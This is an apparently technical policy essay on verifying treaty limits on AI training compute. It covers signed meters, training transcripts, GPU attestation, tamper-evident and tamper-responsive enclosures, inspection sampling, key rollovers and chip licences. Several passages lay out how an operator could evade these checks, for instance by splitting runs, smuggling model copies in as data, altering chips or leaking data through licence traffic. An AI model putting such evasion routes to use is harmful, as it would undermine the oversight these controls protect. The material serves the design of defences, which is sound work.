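The larger danger is data from outside the cluster. A developer could train a model up to the limit, save it, and load it, disguised as ordinary training data, into a second cluster whose log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest recording a digital fingerprint of all incoming data and accepting large amounts only if an auditor has inspected the data or can confirm that it has existed for a certain time.

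A long enough delay between runs would make it unattractive to split training into several runs to get around a compute limit. If each run had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP and the saved model then had to wait three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs and nine waits, which would add 27 months to the training time. The delay would also hold up new data that nobody had inspected, which honest developers would dislike.

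This is the most complete answer so far to the problem of missing chips. An unmonitored chip can do any amount of work, but its results have to enter the monitored cluster as outside data. But Petrie and Aarne have only sketched the protocol, and it assumes that a guarantee processor guards every route into and out of every chip.

### Checking the training record

A verifier can also work backwards from the developer's records. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed what became known as training transcripts. As Petrie and Aarne describe the scheme, the hardware takes snapshots of a chip's memory at random times and securely stores their fingerprints. During an audit, the developer must produce matching snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how the model got from one to the next. The verifier can then re-run some of those steps.

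A verifier can use a training transcript to check both the reported compute and whether any runs were left out. The verifier calculates the compute from the size of the model and the number of tokens, using the 6ND rule. If a randomly chosen chip has a fingerprint that matches none of the declared runs, the operator must have used that chip for something else. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that this kind of logging on individual chips was one to five years away.

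Re-running a training step on a large cluster can give a slightly different result, because the cluster may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding errors. A verifier who demands an exact match may therefore accuse an honest developer, but allowing for differences gives a dishonest one room to cheat.

Researchers are trying two ways to handle numerical variation when checking a training run. *OVIG* (2026) compares the corrections that training makes to the weights and allows for the usual amount of variation, on the grounds that exact replay is difficult in well-optimised systems. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) instead packages each training step so that someone else can repeat it exactly. The system takes a quick fingerprint of the model after every update and re-runs a random sample of updates.

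Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, it increased training time by no more than 19% and memory use by no more than 11%. The same slowdown would lengthen the 29-day run in the example by up to five and a half days. That is a substantial delay, but an operator who had to prove compliance might accept it. Nobody has shown that the increases would be similar for a model 500 times larger.

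The design was meant to make scientific results easier to trust, and that purpose affects how secure it is. The practical version runs a scrambled program on the trainer's own machine and assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That assumption may be good enough for a public leaderboard, but a state could probably copy or alter the program, so a treaty would need protected hardware in its place.

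The cryptographic alternative would not require that trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show, without revealing the model, that it had carried out every step correctly. But Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a single update of a trillion-weight model would take about a day, and training requires many thousands of updates.

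*ReplayAudit* (2026), a November paper on checking contractors who fine-tune models for customers, uses readings from the run to help decide which parts to replay, which could make each replay more informative. But like the other recent schemes, it starts from a declared run. Only the fingerprints from individual chips help find undeclared runs.

### Current chips can attest as a group

Attestation can now work across several GPUs. Many governance papers say it can't, which was mostly true when they were written. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, could work together in a protected mode, but that the data passing between them over Nvidia's fast links was unencrypted.

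The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a remote party can check the whole arrangement by combining a signed report from the main processor with one from the GPUs. In *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Yin and Wang tested the feature on a server with eight B300 chips, which the owner can divide into protected groups of one, two, four or eight.

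Two GPUs in a protected group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, and matrix multiplication on a single GPU ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Data moved much more slowly than usual between the GPU and the main processor, which slowed a chatbot server by 13–27%. Training might slow down less because it moves less data along that route, but Yin and Wang did not measure this. A software bug also prevented them from running work on all eight GPUs together.

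Yin and Wang found that the signed reports cover the GPUs and the protected software, but neither the program that sets up the links nor the routing tables that determine where the data can go. This gap matters for counting because the routing tables would show which chips worked together. Yin and Wang worry about a cloud customer who has to trust the company that owns the machine. The problem is worse for a verifier, because the owner is the party under suspicion.

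Nvidia advertises that its newest system, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across an entire rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. The system has entered production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. In June, a speaker at the CC Summit (2026) said it was still a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system, but also presented Nvidia's solution for joining several machines.

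Even at 72 GPUs per rack, the run in the example would need about 1,400 racks, and the verifier would have to establish that all of them were part of the run. Attestation can also confirm that an approved meter is running, but it doesn't count the chips' operations itself, so someone would still have to supply the meter.

### Training spread over several sites

O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers want to train one model on several smaller clusters in different places, perhaps different countries. If the developer in the example used four sites with 25,000 chips each, each site would do 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each site's manager could honestly report a run well below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

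If all four sites used Petrie and Aarne's logs, the split would make no difference, because the counts would be passed along with the data. But if one site were outside the agreement, its results would arrive as outside data, and the verifier would have to notice them.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to discourage people from using clusters in parallel. This seems right for ordinary training, in which chips exchange results about once a second. But the delay would barely affect methods designed for slow connections. If two sites exchanged results once an hour, a ten-second delay would slow them by about 0.3%.

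The amount of data may be a better clue. A full copy of a trillion-weight model takes up about 2 terabytes, so one copy could easily hide among the training data, which might amount to 70 terabytes of text. Hourly copies over 29 days would total about 1,400 terabytes, which would be hard to explain. But developers have legitimate reasons to compress these exchanges, and each improvement would make the clue weaker. How much they can compress them is a question for study, and the answer directly affects whether the log can work.

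### Which parts need a built meter

Researchers can settle the choice of metric on existing machines. They could train models of known size on known amounts of data, using several number formats, and compare each counter with the 6ND rule. This doesn't require a secure device, and neither does measuring the error rates of timing puzzles or the overhead of recording a larger training run. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock speed on the machine they used, so someone with fuller access could improve on their energy limits fairly quickly.

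Study can also find mistakes in the rules for combining logs. A simulation of 100,000 chips could test these rules with machines that fail, restart or report false data. The simulation would not show whether a real guarantee processor could read the traffic fast enough, or whether data could reach the chip by a route the designers had overlooked.

The signed meter has to be built, because its main weakness is how the operator could tamper with the particular circuits and code that produce the reading. Comparing the three architectures further on paper is unlikely to reveal much more. A reasonable first prototype would be a single server with eight Blackwell GPUs, signed operation counts and a combined log, plus a power meter that the verifier owns. Its builders could check whether the count, the energy and the 6ND rule are roughly consistent on jobs run without tampering, then pay outsiders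 to try to make the meter undercount without anyone noticing. They would need Nvidia's help with the firmware, and getting that help may take longer than the engineering.

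## Can a chip be protected from its own owner?

The signed meter and the combined log both depend on the operator being unable to alter the chip or copy its key, which is hard to ensure when the operator owns the chip.

Measures against outsiders don't protect a chip from its owner. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers the protection of model weights from theft, calls for guarded entrances, shielded buildings and shielded racks. None of these would stop a developer from altering its own chips, because the developer employs the guards.

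The owner also has time to practise. Ruining 50 H100s in a laboratory, at $30,000 each, would cost $1.5 million, which is very little to a state.

Petrie and Aarne use Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass emissions tests, as an example of how much cheating even a company can organise. They think a state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one that had openly abandoned it might use thousands. The equipment is also becoming easier to get. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion beams that can image and alter chips are getting cheaper, and chip makers need similar equipment to find faults in their own products.

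*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that physical attacks since 2025 have undermined the trusted execution environments on server processors, whose makers say such attacks are out of scope. The H100's protections don't cover physical attacks either.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying a GPU by peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. In small tests, they recognised individual chips with up to 100% accuracy. This would make it harder for another device to impersonate a chip using a copied key. But it would only show which chip had replied, not whether the owner had altered the meter on that chip.

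### Resistance, evidence and response

O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as hardware that makes an attack too expensive for some relevant attackers, but not all. They distinguish it from tamper-evident hardware, which shows that an attack has happened, and tamper-responsive hardware, which reacts to one.

"Tamper-proof" here means that no relevant attacker has the ability and budget to defeat the hardware, so whether a device qualifies depends on the threat model. An enclosure could be tamper-proof against a cloud company but only tamper-resistant against a state.

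Petrie and Aarne match the kind of protection to the purpose. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors visit in December to check the past year. The inspectors can tell whether to trust the meters by checking whether the seals are intact. Evidence of tampering is therefore enough for checking past use, and the chips don't have to do anything when someone opens them.

Suppose that for the next three years each chip must run only with a licence, even if its owner leaves the treaty. A seal that shows tampering is no help once the owner has stopped admitting the inspectors who would check it. The enclosure has to respond to tampering by disabling the chip before the attacker can reach the part that checks the licence.

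Protecting secrets also requires a response to tampering, but a milder one. If a thief opens a server to steal a model, erasing the model and its keys is enough, and the hardware can survive. But the protection needs to be harder to defeat, because a single successful theft may give away the whole model, whereas someone who wants to escape a licensing scheme might have to alter thousands of chips.

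### A mesh around the chip

Companies have put security enclosures around small cryptographic devices for decades. FIPS 140, the American standard for such devices, has four levels. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four products from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest level. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM device.

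This is a decent record, but it is hard to know how far it extends because the makers publish little about their defences. The *AI Security Priorities* (2026) research agenda also notes that the latest version of the standard does not explicitly include state attackers in its scope. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

The most established technique is a sensing mesh. A thin conducting track winds back and forth across the inside of the enclosure, and a circuit keeps measuring its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall cuts or disturbs the track, which changes the reading. Researchers have built a precise monitoring circuit that works with ordinary circuit boards and costs less than €10.

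Heat is the main obstacle to putting the same mesh around an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Suppose that designers place the mesh between the chip and its cooler, on a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick. The temperature difference across the film is:

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

Here P is the heat, d is the film's thickness, k is its thermal conductivity, and A is its area. Ordinary plastic conducts about 0.2 watts per metre per degree, and the chip might have an area of 16 square centimetres. The film would then make the chip 375°C hotter, which would destroy it. A one-watt security chip of the same size, with the same film, would get only 0.3°C hotter.

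A layer that conducted heat 100 times better would reduce the difference to about 4°C. That is probably tolerable, but the layer would also have to contain a fine mesh and survive repeated heating and cooling.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure too. Air or liquid then has to cross the wall, and every opening is a possible way in. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal foam, which lets air pass but stops anyone from reaching straight through. For liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate entirely inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second liquid at the wall.

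### A key that depends on the enclosure

Tiny manufacturing differences make each mesh unique. A circuit can measure these differences and turn them into a secret key each time the device starts. This is usually called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If someone drills a hole in the mesh, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer produce the right key, so anything encrypted with that key can't be decrypted.

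The enclosure is attractive because it needs no battery while it is switched off. If an attacker drills into an unpowered device, the key will be gone when they switch it on. Researchers have made covers of this kind from standard flexible circuit boards.

One gap in the method that matters for AI chips is speed, because producing the key may take seconds, while an ordinary sensor can respond in milliseconds. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest that the circuit switch to continuous monitoring once it has produced the key, and erase the key if anything changes.

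The other gap affects licensing. Losing the key disables a chip only if the chip can't work without something the key protects. Designers could encrypt the chip's firmware, but every chip of that model may use the same firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one dishonest employee of the chip maker could leak an unencrypted copy and unlock all of those chips. Encrypting calibration data that differs from chip to chip might be safer, provided the owner couldn't work out that data by measuring the chip.

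A large, hot enclosure would probably also be harder to measure. Its walls expand as the chip warms up, and coolant pumps make them vibrate. The circuit has to tolerate these changes while still detecting a very small hole. Tests on a cool, stationary device can't show whether the circuit could still do this after two years in a data centre.

### Radio waves inside the case

A third method senses the whole space inside the enclosure. A transmitter sends radio waves inside a metal case, and a receiver records how they reflect. When someone inserts a tool, the pattern of reflections changes.

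Radio-based tamper detection is one of the few techniques researchers have tested on full-size servers. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022) reports tests on standard 19-inch servers in which a machine pushed needles into the case at precise positions. Under ideal conditions, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside the case.

Radio sensing suits an AI server fairly well because it doesn't have to sit between the chip and the cooler. It could also monitor the metal foam in an air vent, since moving or replacing the foam would alter the reflections. But fans and flowing coolant may disturb the signal, and making the alarm less sensitive to avoid false alarms would let an attacker do more without triggering it. Petrie and Aarne note that the tests they knew of used only metal probes.

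O'Gara and colleagues suggest combining the methods by letting each sensor check the others and trigger their responses, so that an attacker couldn't defeat them one at a time. This is a good defence against someone with a few practice devices, but it would also give honest operators more ways to trigger a false alarm.

### Erasing keys and disabling chips

Commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. The same response would stop an AI chip from signing reports, but the chip could still train models unless it needed the keys to start. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly signal that all is well, so that the verifier would investigate any chip whose signals stopped.

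To restrict how a chip is used after tampering, the response has to disable the chip itself. A capacitor could send a damaging voltage into important circuits, and this might work on existing products. Designers of new chips could instead spread thousands of tiny one-way switches through the circuits. Flipping them would make the chip unusable and would be harder to reverse, but this method requires the chip maker's help.

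A more drastic option is to destroy the chip physically. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes tests on an Nvidia data-centre GPU. Some set-ups pulverised the chip, while others left it intact. The tests covered only what happens after destruction is triggered, not whether a sensor would trigger it correctly. Any such device would need safety approval before a data centre could install it, and a false alarm would be dangerous and expensive.

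### Power when nobody has plugged it in

A responsive enclosure needs backup power in case someone unplugs it, unless its protection comes from a PUF. The AI chip's own power use hardly matters here because the backup only has to run the sensor. A sensor that drew a tenth of a milliwatt would use less than one watt-hour in a year, and a phone battery holds more than ten times that. However, lower-power sensors are usually less precise, and batteries age faster in hot places.

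*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, lists two other possibilities. Shippers could keep the chips powered in transit, as they do with refrigerated food. Or the device could need electricity to hold back its self-destruct mechanism, so that losing power would trigger it. The second option removes the easiest attack, but a flat battery would then destroy an honest owner's chip.

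### Where to draw the boundary

The enclosure could surround one chip, a whole rack, or something in between. Each choice makes some problems easier and others harder.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Protection can start early in the supply chain, and attackers need specialist tools | All the heat must cross a very small area, and data leaving the chip needs encryption |
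| Server tray | Leaves room for sensors and a cooler | Technicians can't replace a single part without opening it |
| Rack | Can use standard dimensions and a few cooling connections | One breach exposes dozens of chips |
| Building | Locks, guards and cameras are already there | The operator controls them |

Larger enclosures are probably faster to design but make repairs more awkward. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops, according to figures Petrie and Aarne cite. At the same rate, a rack of 72 chips would cause about 14 interruptions a year. If one in five required someone to open the rack, that would happen about three times a year.

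A technician and an attacker would trigger a sensor in much the same way. The operator could include spare chips so that the enclosure can stay shut when one fails. This is easier in a rack where every chip connects through central switches than in a grid where each chip passes data to its neighbours. Without spares, inspectors would have to watch the repair and reseal the enclosure, or the operator would have to send the whole unit to a trusted workshop.

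Designers could also rely less on an enclosure by using the scattered security blocks proposed in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Ansari doubts that the planned 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against electrical interference and leaks, because these defences take up a lot of space in smart cards and payment terminals. The blocks might therefore still need an enclosure.

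### Enclosures and servers that exist

In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed a tamper-resistant GPU module among its suggested projects. The closest products and experiments each cover only part of the problem.

Private Machines sells a server called the ENFORCER SRX1. *Private Machines*, a page from its business partner HashiCorp, describes it as the first cloud-ready server certified to the highest level of FIPS 140-2. This is evidence that a certified enclosure can be as large as a server. But the certificate covers security, so it doesn't show that the design could cool a set of frontier accelerators.

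TamperSec's enclosure is meant for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on LessWrong, jonathan h says that it prevents changes as small as a nanometre to a chip and would stop owners from disabling governance mechanisms. The post is an advertisement, and a claim that strong would need published results of attacks by an outside laboratory to support it.

Research unrelated to tampering has made progress on cooling sealed hardware. *Design and characterization of a sealed hybrid-cooled high performance computing server* describes a sealed server with liquid cooling for its main processor and GPUs. The GPU ran 22°C above the surrounding air, but the simulation had predicted 16°C. The researchers considered this good agreement, and for an ordinary server it probably is. For an enclosure with a mesh in the path of the heat, an error of more than a third could determine whether the design works.

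Battaglioli, Lebon and Jenkins, in *Enhancement of an Open Compute Project (OCP) server thermal management*, report that independent tests of another sealed server technology recovered up to 98% of the heat, with water at 65°C or more. So a sealed box can get rid of its heat. But nobody designed these boxes to keep out an owner with a laboratory, and adding that protection might make the cooling less effective.

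Commercial demand could help. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance anyway to protect their model weights, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for accelerators that can protect a model even under physical attack. A verifier could use much of the resulting hardware, but would still need to establish that the owner couldn't switch off the protection. A company buying the hardware for its own use might reasonably want that option.

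### How many chips must inspectors check?

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. Suppose the operator has altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors choose 300 at random. As with the gateway's records, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The result depends mainly on the share that the operator has altered:

| Share of chips altered | One visit, 300 chips | Four visits, 300 chips each |
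|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 11% |

The last column assumes that inspectors take a new random sample each time and that the altered chips stay in use. Both columns assume that inspectors always recognise tampering. If they recognise it only half the time, the 95% falls to 78%.

This approach works well against an operator that needs many altered chips. Hiding a large training run might require changing the meters on thousands of chips, which is more than 1% of a site with 100,000. The approach works badly where a few are enough, such as when a handful of bridging devices could defeat a limit on cluster size. Inspectors would probably miss ten altered chips out of 100,000 for years.

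The operator could also hide the altered chips. Petrie and Aarne note that a company might report them as lost or otherwise unavailable. This would be believable in a large data centre, where parts fail all the time. Inspectors could ask to see the remains of failed chips and treat any missing chip as an altered one, although honest operators would then have to keep much better records.

A seal is also useful only if the inspector can see it. Entrust's *Physical Security*, the manual for a line of security modules, describes one module whose inner part is covered in hard resin that would show signs of an attack, but the sealed outer case prevents anyone from inspecting the resin. To look at a seal on a chip inside a liquid-cooled rack, an inspector might have to shut down and drain the rack. Checking 300 chips that way would be a major operation, so designers should probably put evidence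 of tampering on the outside or let inspectors read it electronically.

### When the enclosure makes a mistake

A responsive enclosure can disable the chips of an operator that has done nothing wrong. If 0.1% of 100,000 enclosures trigger falsely each year, and each false trigger permanently disables a chip, the operator loses 100 chips a year. At $30,000 each, that is $3 million a year on a cluster worth $3 billion.

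The interruptions also seem manageable compared with those developers already deal with. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1%, about eight chips would disable themselves during a 29-day training run. If the run failed as often per chip as the Llama 3 run did, it would stop about 1,560 times in that period anyway.

Showing that an enclosure meets this rate is much harder. If 3,000 enclosures run for a year without a false trigger, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false-trigger rate is at most about 0.1% a year.

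The calculation also treats false triggers as independent. A coolant leak, an earthquake or a long power cut could affect an entire building at once. If the enclosures treated the loss of power as an attack, the operator could lose far more than 100 devices in a single outage. Engineers can test for this by cutting the power, shaking the racks and overheating the coolant, so they don't need thousands of enclosures to find the worst problems.

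Some existing products reduce the damage by making the response reversible. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, the company's security modules lock when they detect tampering and stay locked until an authorized person clears the alarm or resets the device. An AI chip could similarly stay locked until an inspector examined it and issued new keys. This seems sensible while the operator is cooperating, but an operator that has abandoned the agreement could also attack the unlocking mechanism.

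### Is evidence of tampering a high enough standard?

Ansari argues, mainly on grounds of cost, that a chip can be protected from its owner even when the owner is a state. A state can open a chip in a laboratory, but doing this carefully to thousands of chips would be very expensive. The hardware only has to make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and smaller groups, and leave detectable traces when a state cheats. Ansari compares this to nuclear inspections, which use records, visits and remote surveillance to check on material the state still holds.

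Petrie and Aarne similarly consider a mechanism secure enough if the effort and risk of getting around it outweigh the benefit for most actors in most circumstances. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would add to the risk of getting caught, so the enclosure would not have to provide all of the deterrence.

The flexHEG memo sets a much stricter standard. It requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the checks, even through highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the device. It argues that penalties may be useless if a violation leads to an AI catastrophe before anyone can impose them.

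This argument is strongest on timing. The training run in the earlier example takes 29 days. If inspectors visit every three months, an operator could open its chips the day after a visit and finish the model about two months before the next one. The inspectors would find the broken seals, but by then the operator could have copied the model anywhere. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem in principle, but diverted material usually needs further work before it becomes a weapon, while a trained model may be ready to use.

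More frequent visits would help, and so would seals that reported their condition every hour, since the verifier would learn almost immediately if many were opened at once. But electronic seals depend on keys and sensors of their own, and the operator could blame a network fault when they stopped reporting. The treaty would need to specify how long a seal can go without reporting before inspectors can demand to see the chip.

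Attacks on individual chips may also be easier to scale than Ansari suggests. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The comparison is loose because those workers did not have to defeat a security enclosure, but the reports show that people will take apart expensive chips in large numbers when there is enough money in it. Laboratory work might find an attack that technicians could then repeat quickly with ordinary tools.

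Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seal designs can apparently be broken, though they think it would be difficult to do this across much of a data centre unnoticed. Neither seals nor self-destruct mechanisms would help against a flaw inserted before the enclosure was closed. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states, because one change at the factory could affect every chip. States that helped design the enclosure could also build weaknesses into it.

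Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different purposes in mind. For a treaty whose members want to remain in it, tamper evidence seems good enough if a violation would require altering many chips and the verifier would learn of it within days. Usage licences need the stricter standard, but no public test shows that anyone can meet it for an AI accelerator. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions of their design may have to compromise on security.

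### Deciding what to build, then attacking it

Before anyone tests an enclosure, its designers need to choose its boundary, write a repair procedure and, most importantly, decide whether it must show evidence of tampering or respond to it. Otherwise, a laboratory might spend a year attacking an enclosure that no data centre could use.

Study should also set the pass mark in advance, which could include the attacker's budget, the number of practice devices, the time allowed, and the share of altered chips that inspectors must detect. Simulations can rule out designs that would overheat, and researchers can measure existing radio sensors near working fans and pumps. Much of this would take only months.

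After that, further analysis is unlikely to settle much. Petrie and Aarne say it is difficult to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each additional enclosure. This cost is probably the most important unknown. Suppose, using invented figures, that the first successful attack costs $5 million. If each later one costs $10,000, altering 1,000 chips costs $15 million, or half the price of the chips. If each costs $1 million, the total is about $1 billion, and most attackers would find it easier to buy undeclared chips. Nobody can tell from a drawing which case is closer to the truth, because the cost depends on what skilled people learn as they open one device after another.

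A useful test would therefore continue after the first successful attack. Several outside laboratories could each receive perhaps 30 identical enclosures with working accelerators inside, along with the full design. They would record the time, equipment and cost of every attempt, including failures. Inspectors who didn't know which units the laboratories had opened would then try to identify them in a larger group. This would measure both how well the enclosure resists attack and how well it shows signs of tampering.

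A successful attack on the enclosure would be more conclusive than a failed one, because if a university laboratory with a modest budget can open it undetected, a state certainly can. A state might also succeed where every laboratory failed, since it has more people and perhaps secret methods. Governments could reduce this uncertainty by having their own specialists attack the enclosure, although each would be tempted to keep its best attacks secret. That temptation is a good reason for both sides of a treaty between rivals to test the enclosure before either relies on it.

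## Who may change the rules on a chip, and who holds the keys?

Even a chip that no laboratory could open would install a harmful update with a valid signature. Security therefore also depends on three kinds of private key. The device key stays inside the chip and signs the chip's reports. The firmware key signs updates and currently belongs to the chip maker. The licence key signs usage licences and would belong to whoever issues them.

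Someone who steals a device key can impersonate one chip, but a stolen firmware or licence key could affect every chip that trusts it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, argues that whoever holds the licence key is the governing authority.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

A device key can cause trouble at every stage of a chip's life:

| Stage | Who could misuse the key | What happens if it leaks |
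|---|---|---|
| Creation | Factory staff who keep a copy | Someone else can forge the chip's reports from its first day |
| Registration | A registrar who lists a key that belongs to no real chip | The thief's forgeries look genuine, because they match the registered public key |
| Use | An owner who extracts the key | Another device can sign in the chip's place |
| Replacement | Anyone who can get their own key accepted as the new one | The old key stays useful to a thief until verifiers stop trusting it |
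| Revocation | Whoever controls the list of revoked keys, by cutting off honest chips | Every report since the leak is doubtful, and nobody may know when the leak happened |
| Retirement | An owner who declares a chip dead but keeps its key | The dead chip can appear to go on reporting |

In the design Aarne and Petrie describe in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the factory would also install the public keys of the states that approve updates. If the factory secretly added another key, whoever held the matching private key could sign updates too. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one of them. They also suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

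### Replacing a key that millions of machines trust

Firmware and licence keys are harder to replace than device keys, because every chip has to be updated with the new one. The internet's domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, provides a publicly well-documented example of such a replacement. Computers called resolvers look up the addresses, and many check the answers using signatures that ultimately depend on a single root key.

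IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable for the latest key replacement. The new key was generated in April 2024 and published in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically were due to trust it after seeing it signed by the old key for a month. It took over on 11 October 2026, and the old key is due to be revoked in January 2027. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) relays a statement from ICANN, the nonprofit that manages the key, that the switch went as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the switch had affected some systems.

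This was only the second replacement of the key since 2010. The first was due in October 2017, but ICANN postponed it by a year because of confusing signals from the root servers, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). ICANN signs with the key at public ceremonies. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* reports that seven keyholders shared a backup.

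Chips would be easier to check than resolvers in one respect, because a chip could attest to the keys it trusts. Two days before the 2026 switch, Huston (2026), in *Rolling the root key*, was still asking how many resolvers had the new key. But people who run resolvers want the key replacement to succeed, while the owner of a restricted chip might prefer it to fail.

The procedure is also less useful after a key is stolen. If the old key is used to introduce the new one, a thief with the old key can try to introduce their own. ICANN's long standby period helps because resolvers already have the next key, so ICANN can switch to it early.

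### An update from proposal to installation

Suppose engineers discover that a chip's meter misses some 8-bit operations. The repair would go through six steps:

1. Proposal. The engineers write new firmware. One of them could hide a second change in it.
2. Review. Experts for each approving state read the code and check that it produces the exact file they will sign. A state that finds a flaw could keep quiet and exploit it later.
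3. Signing. The approvers sign a digital fingerprint of the file. Anyone with enough stolen keys could sign a different one.
4. Delivery. The file can travel by any channel, including a storage device that someone carries into a site with no internet connection. A courier could delay it but couldn't alter it without spoiling the signatures.
5. Installation. The chip checks the signatures and loads the firmware. The operator could put this off.
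6. Rollback protection. The chip raises a stored minimum version number that can never go down, so the owner can't return to the faulty meter.

Rollback protection blocks a flawed release only after the chip's minimum version number has risen above that release's version. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, points out that an owner who has not yet installed a later version can exploit a flaw in a signed release indefinitely. Petrie therefore wants chips to attest to both their minimum version number and the firmware they are running.

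If chips only report on their use, updates can be voluntary, because each report shows which firmware version produced it. If an update contains new rules that chips must follow, an operator could avoid them by not installing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a minimum firmware version in each usage licence, so that a chip with older firmware stops working when its current licence runs out. The firmware could also expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest a lifetime of about a month for the first versions, so that bugs are fixed quickly. A state could still wait until the last permitted day to install an update with a strict new rule, while its rivals were already following that rule.

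### What a usage licence contains

Petrie's 2024 design is meant to work on existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that contains a device number, a licence number and an allowance. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has already used. Petrie's example of an allowance is 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

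When the chip starts, it checks the licence, records its number as used, and begins counting down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. The owner could stockpile licences in case the regulator later stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

If a chip records used licences in ordinary memory, its owner can reuse a licence by copying the memory beforehand and restoring it afterwards. Petrie would rather use tiny fuses that can't be reset, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, monthly licences need 60 over five years and weekly licences need 260. Switching the chip off also wastes the rest of its current licence, so a chip with 100 spare fuses and monthly licences could restart only about 40 extra times in five years, which seems too few for a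 busy data centre. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number each time it starts and wait for a signed reply.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so if someone steals the matching private key, the chip maker can issue an update with a new public key. The chip maker could also use an update to replace the regulator's key with its own. Petrie argues that chip makers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest, but this design would make it technically possible for them to do so.

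### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's later proposal, requires a separate licence for each of a chip's thousands of security blocks. A block generates a new 128-bit random number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer signs a licence valid only for that number. The block then checks the signature using a public key built into its circuit.

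With this design, the blocks don't have to remember old licences, and the main version has no secret on the chip for an owner to extract. But it needs far more signatures than the firmware design. The proposal's example of a million chips, with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, would require 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. The firmware design with monthly licences would require only about 33,000 a day for the same number of chips.

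How often a key signs affects how safely the issuer can store it. ICANN can bring out the root key for occasional ceremonies, but a key that signs 23,000 licences a second must always be available to working servers. The issuer could keep its main key offline and use it to approve a new working key each day, but then every block would have to check two signatures.

The random numbers also have to leave the data centre. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip and acknowledges that this may worry operators of isolated sites. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so a spy could hide stolen information among them. A site with 100,000 chips would send out about a gigabyte in each round of licensing. At two rounds a day, leaking a trillion-weight model this way would take nearly three years, but a password or a description of a new training method would fit easily into one round. Petrie's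 numbered licences avoid this risk because they can arrive through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction.

### When an algorithm has to be replaced

The security blocks use a signature scheme in which a powerful enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key. An update could give firmware a new algorithm, but the public key in a security block and the circuit that uses it are fixed. Petrie prefers a permanent key because one written after manufacture would be easier to set wrongly, by accident or on purpose. But when cryptography built into hardware becomes outdated, the hardware has to be replaced, a limitation that Ansari also notes for trusted execution environments.

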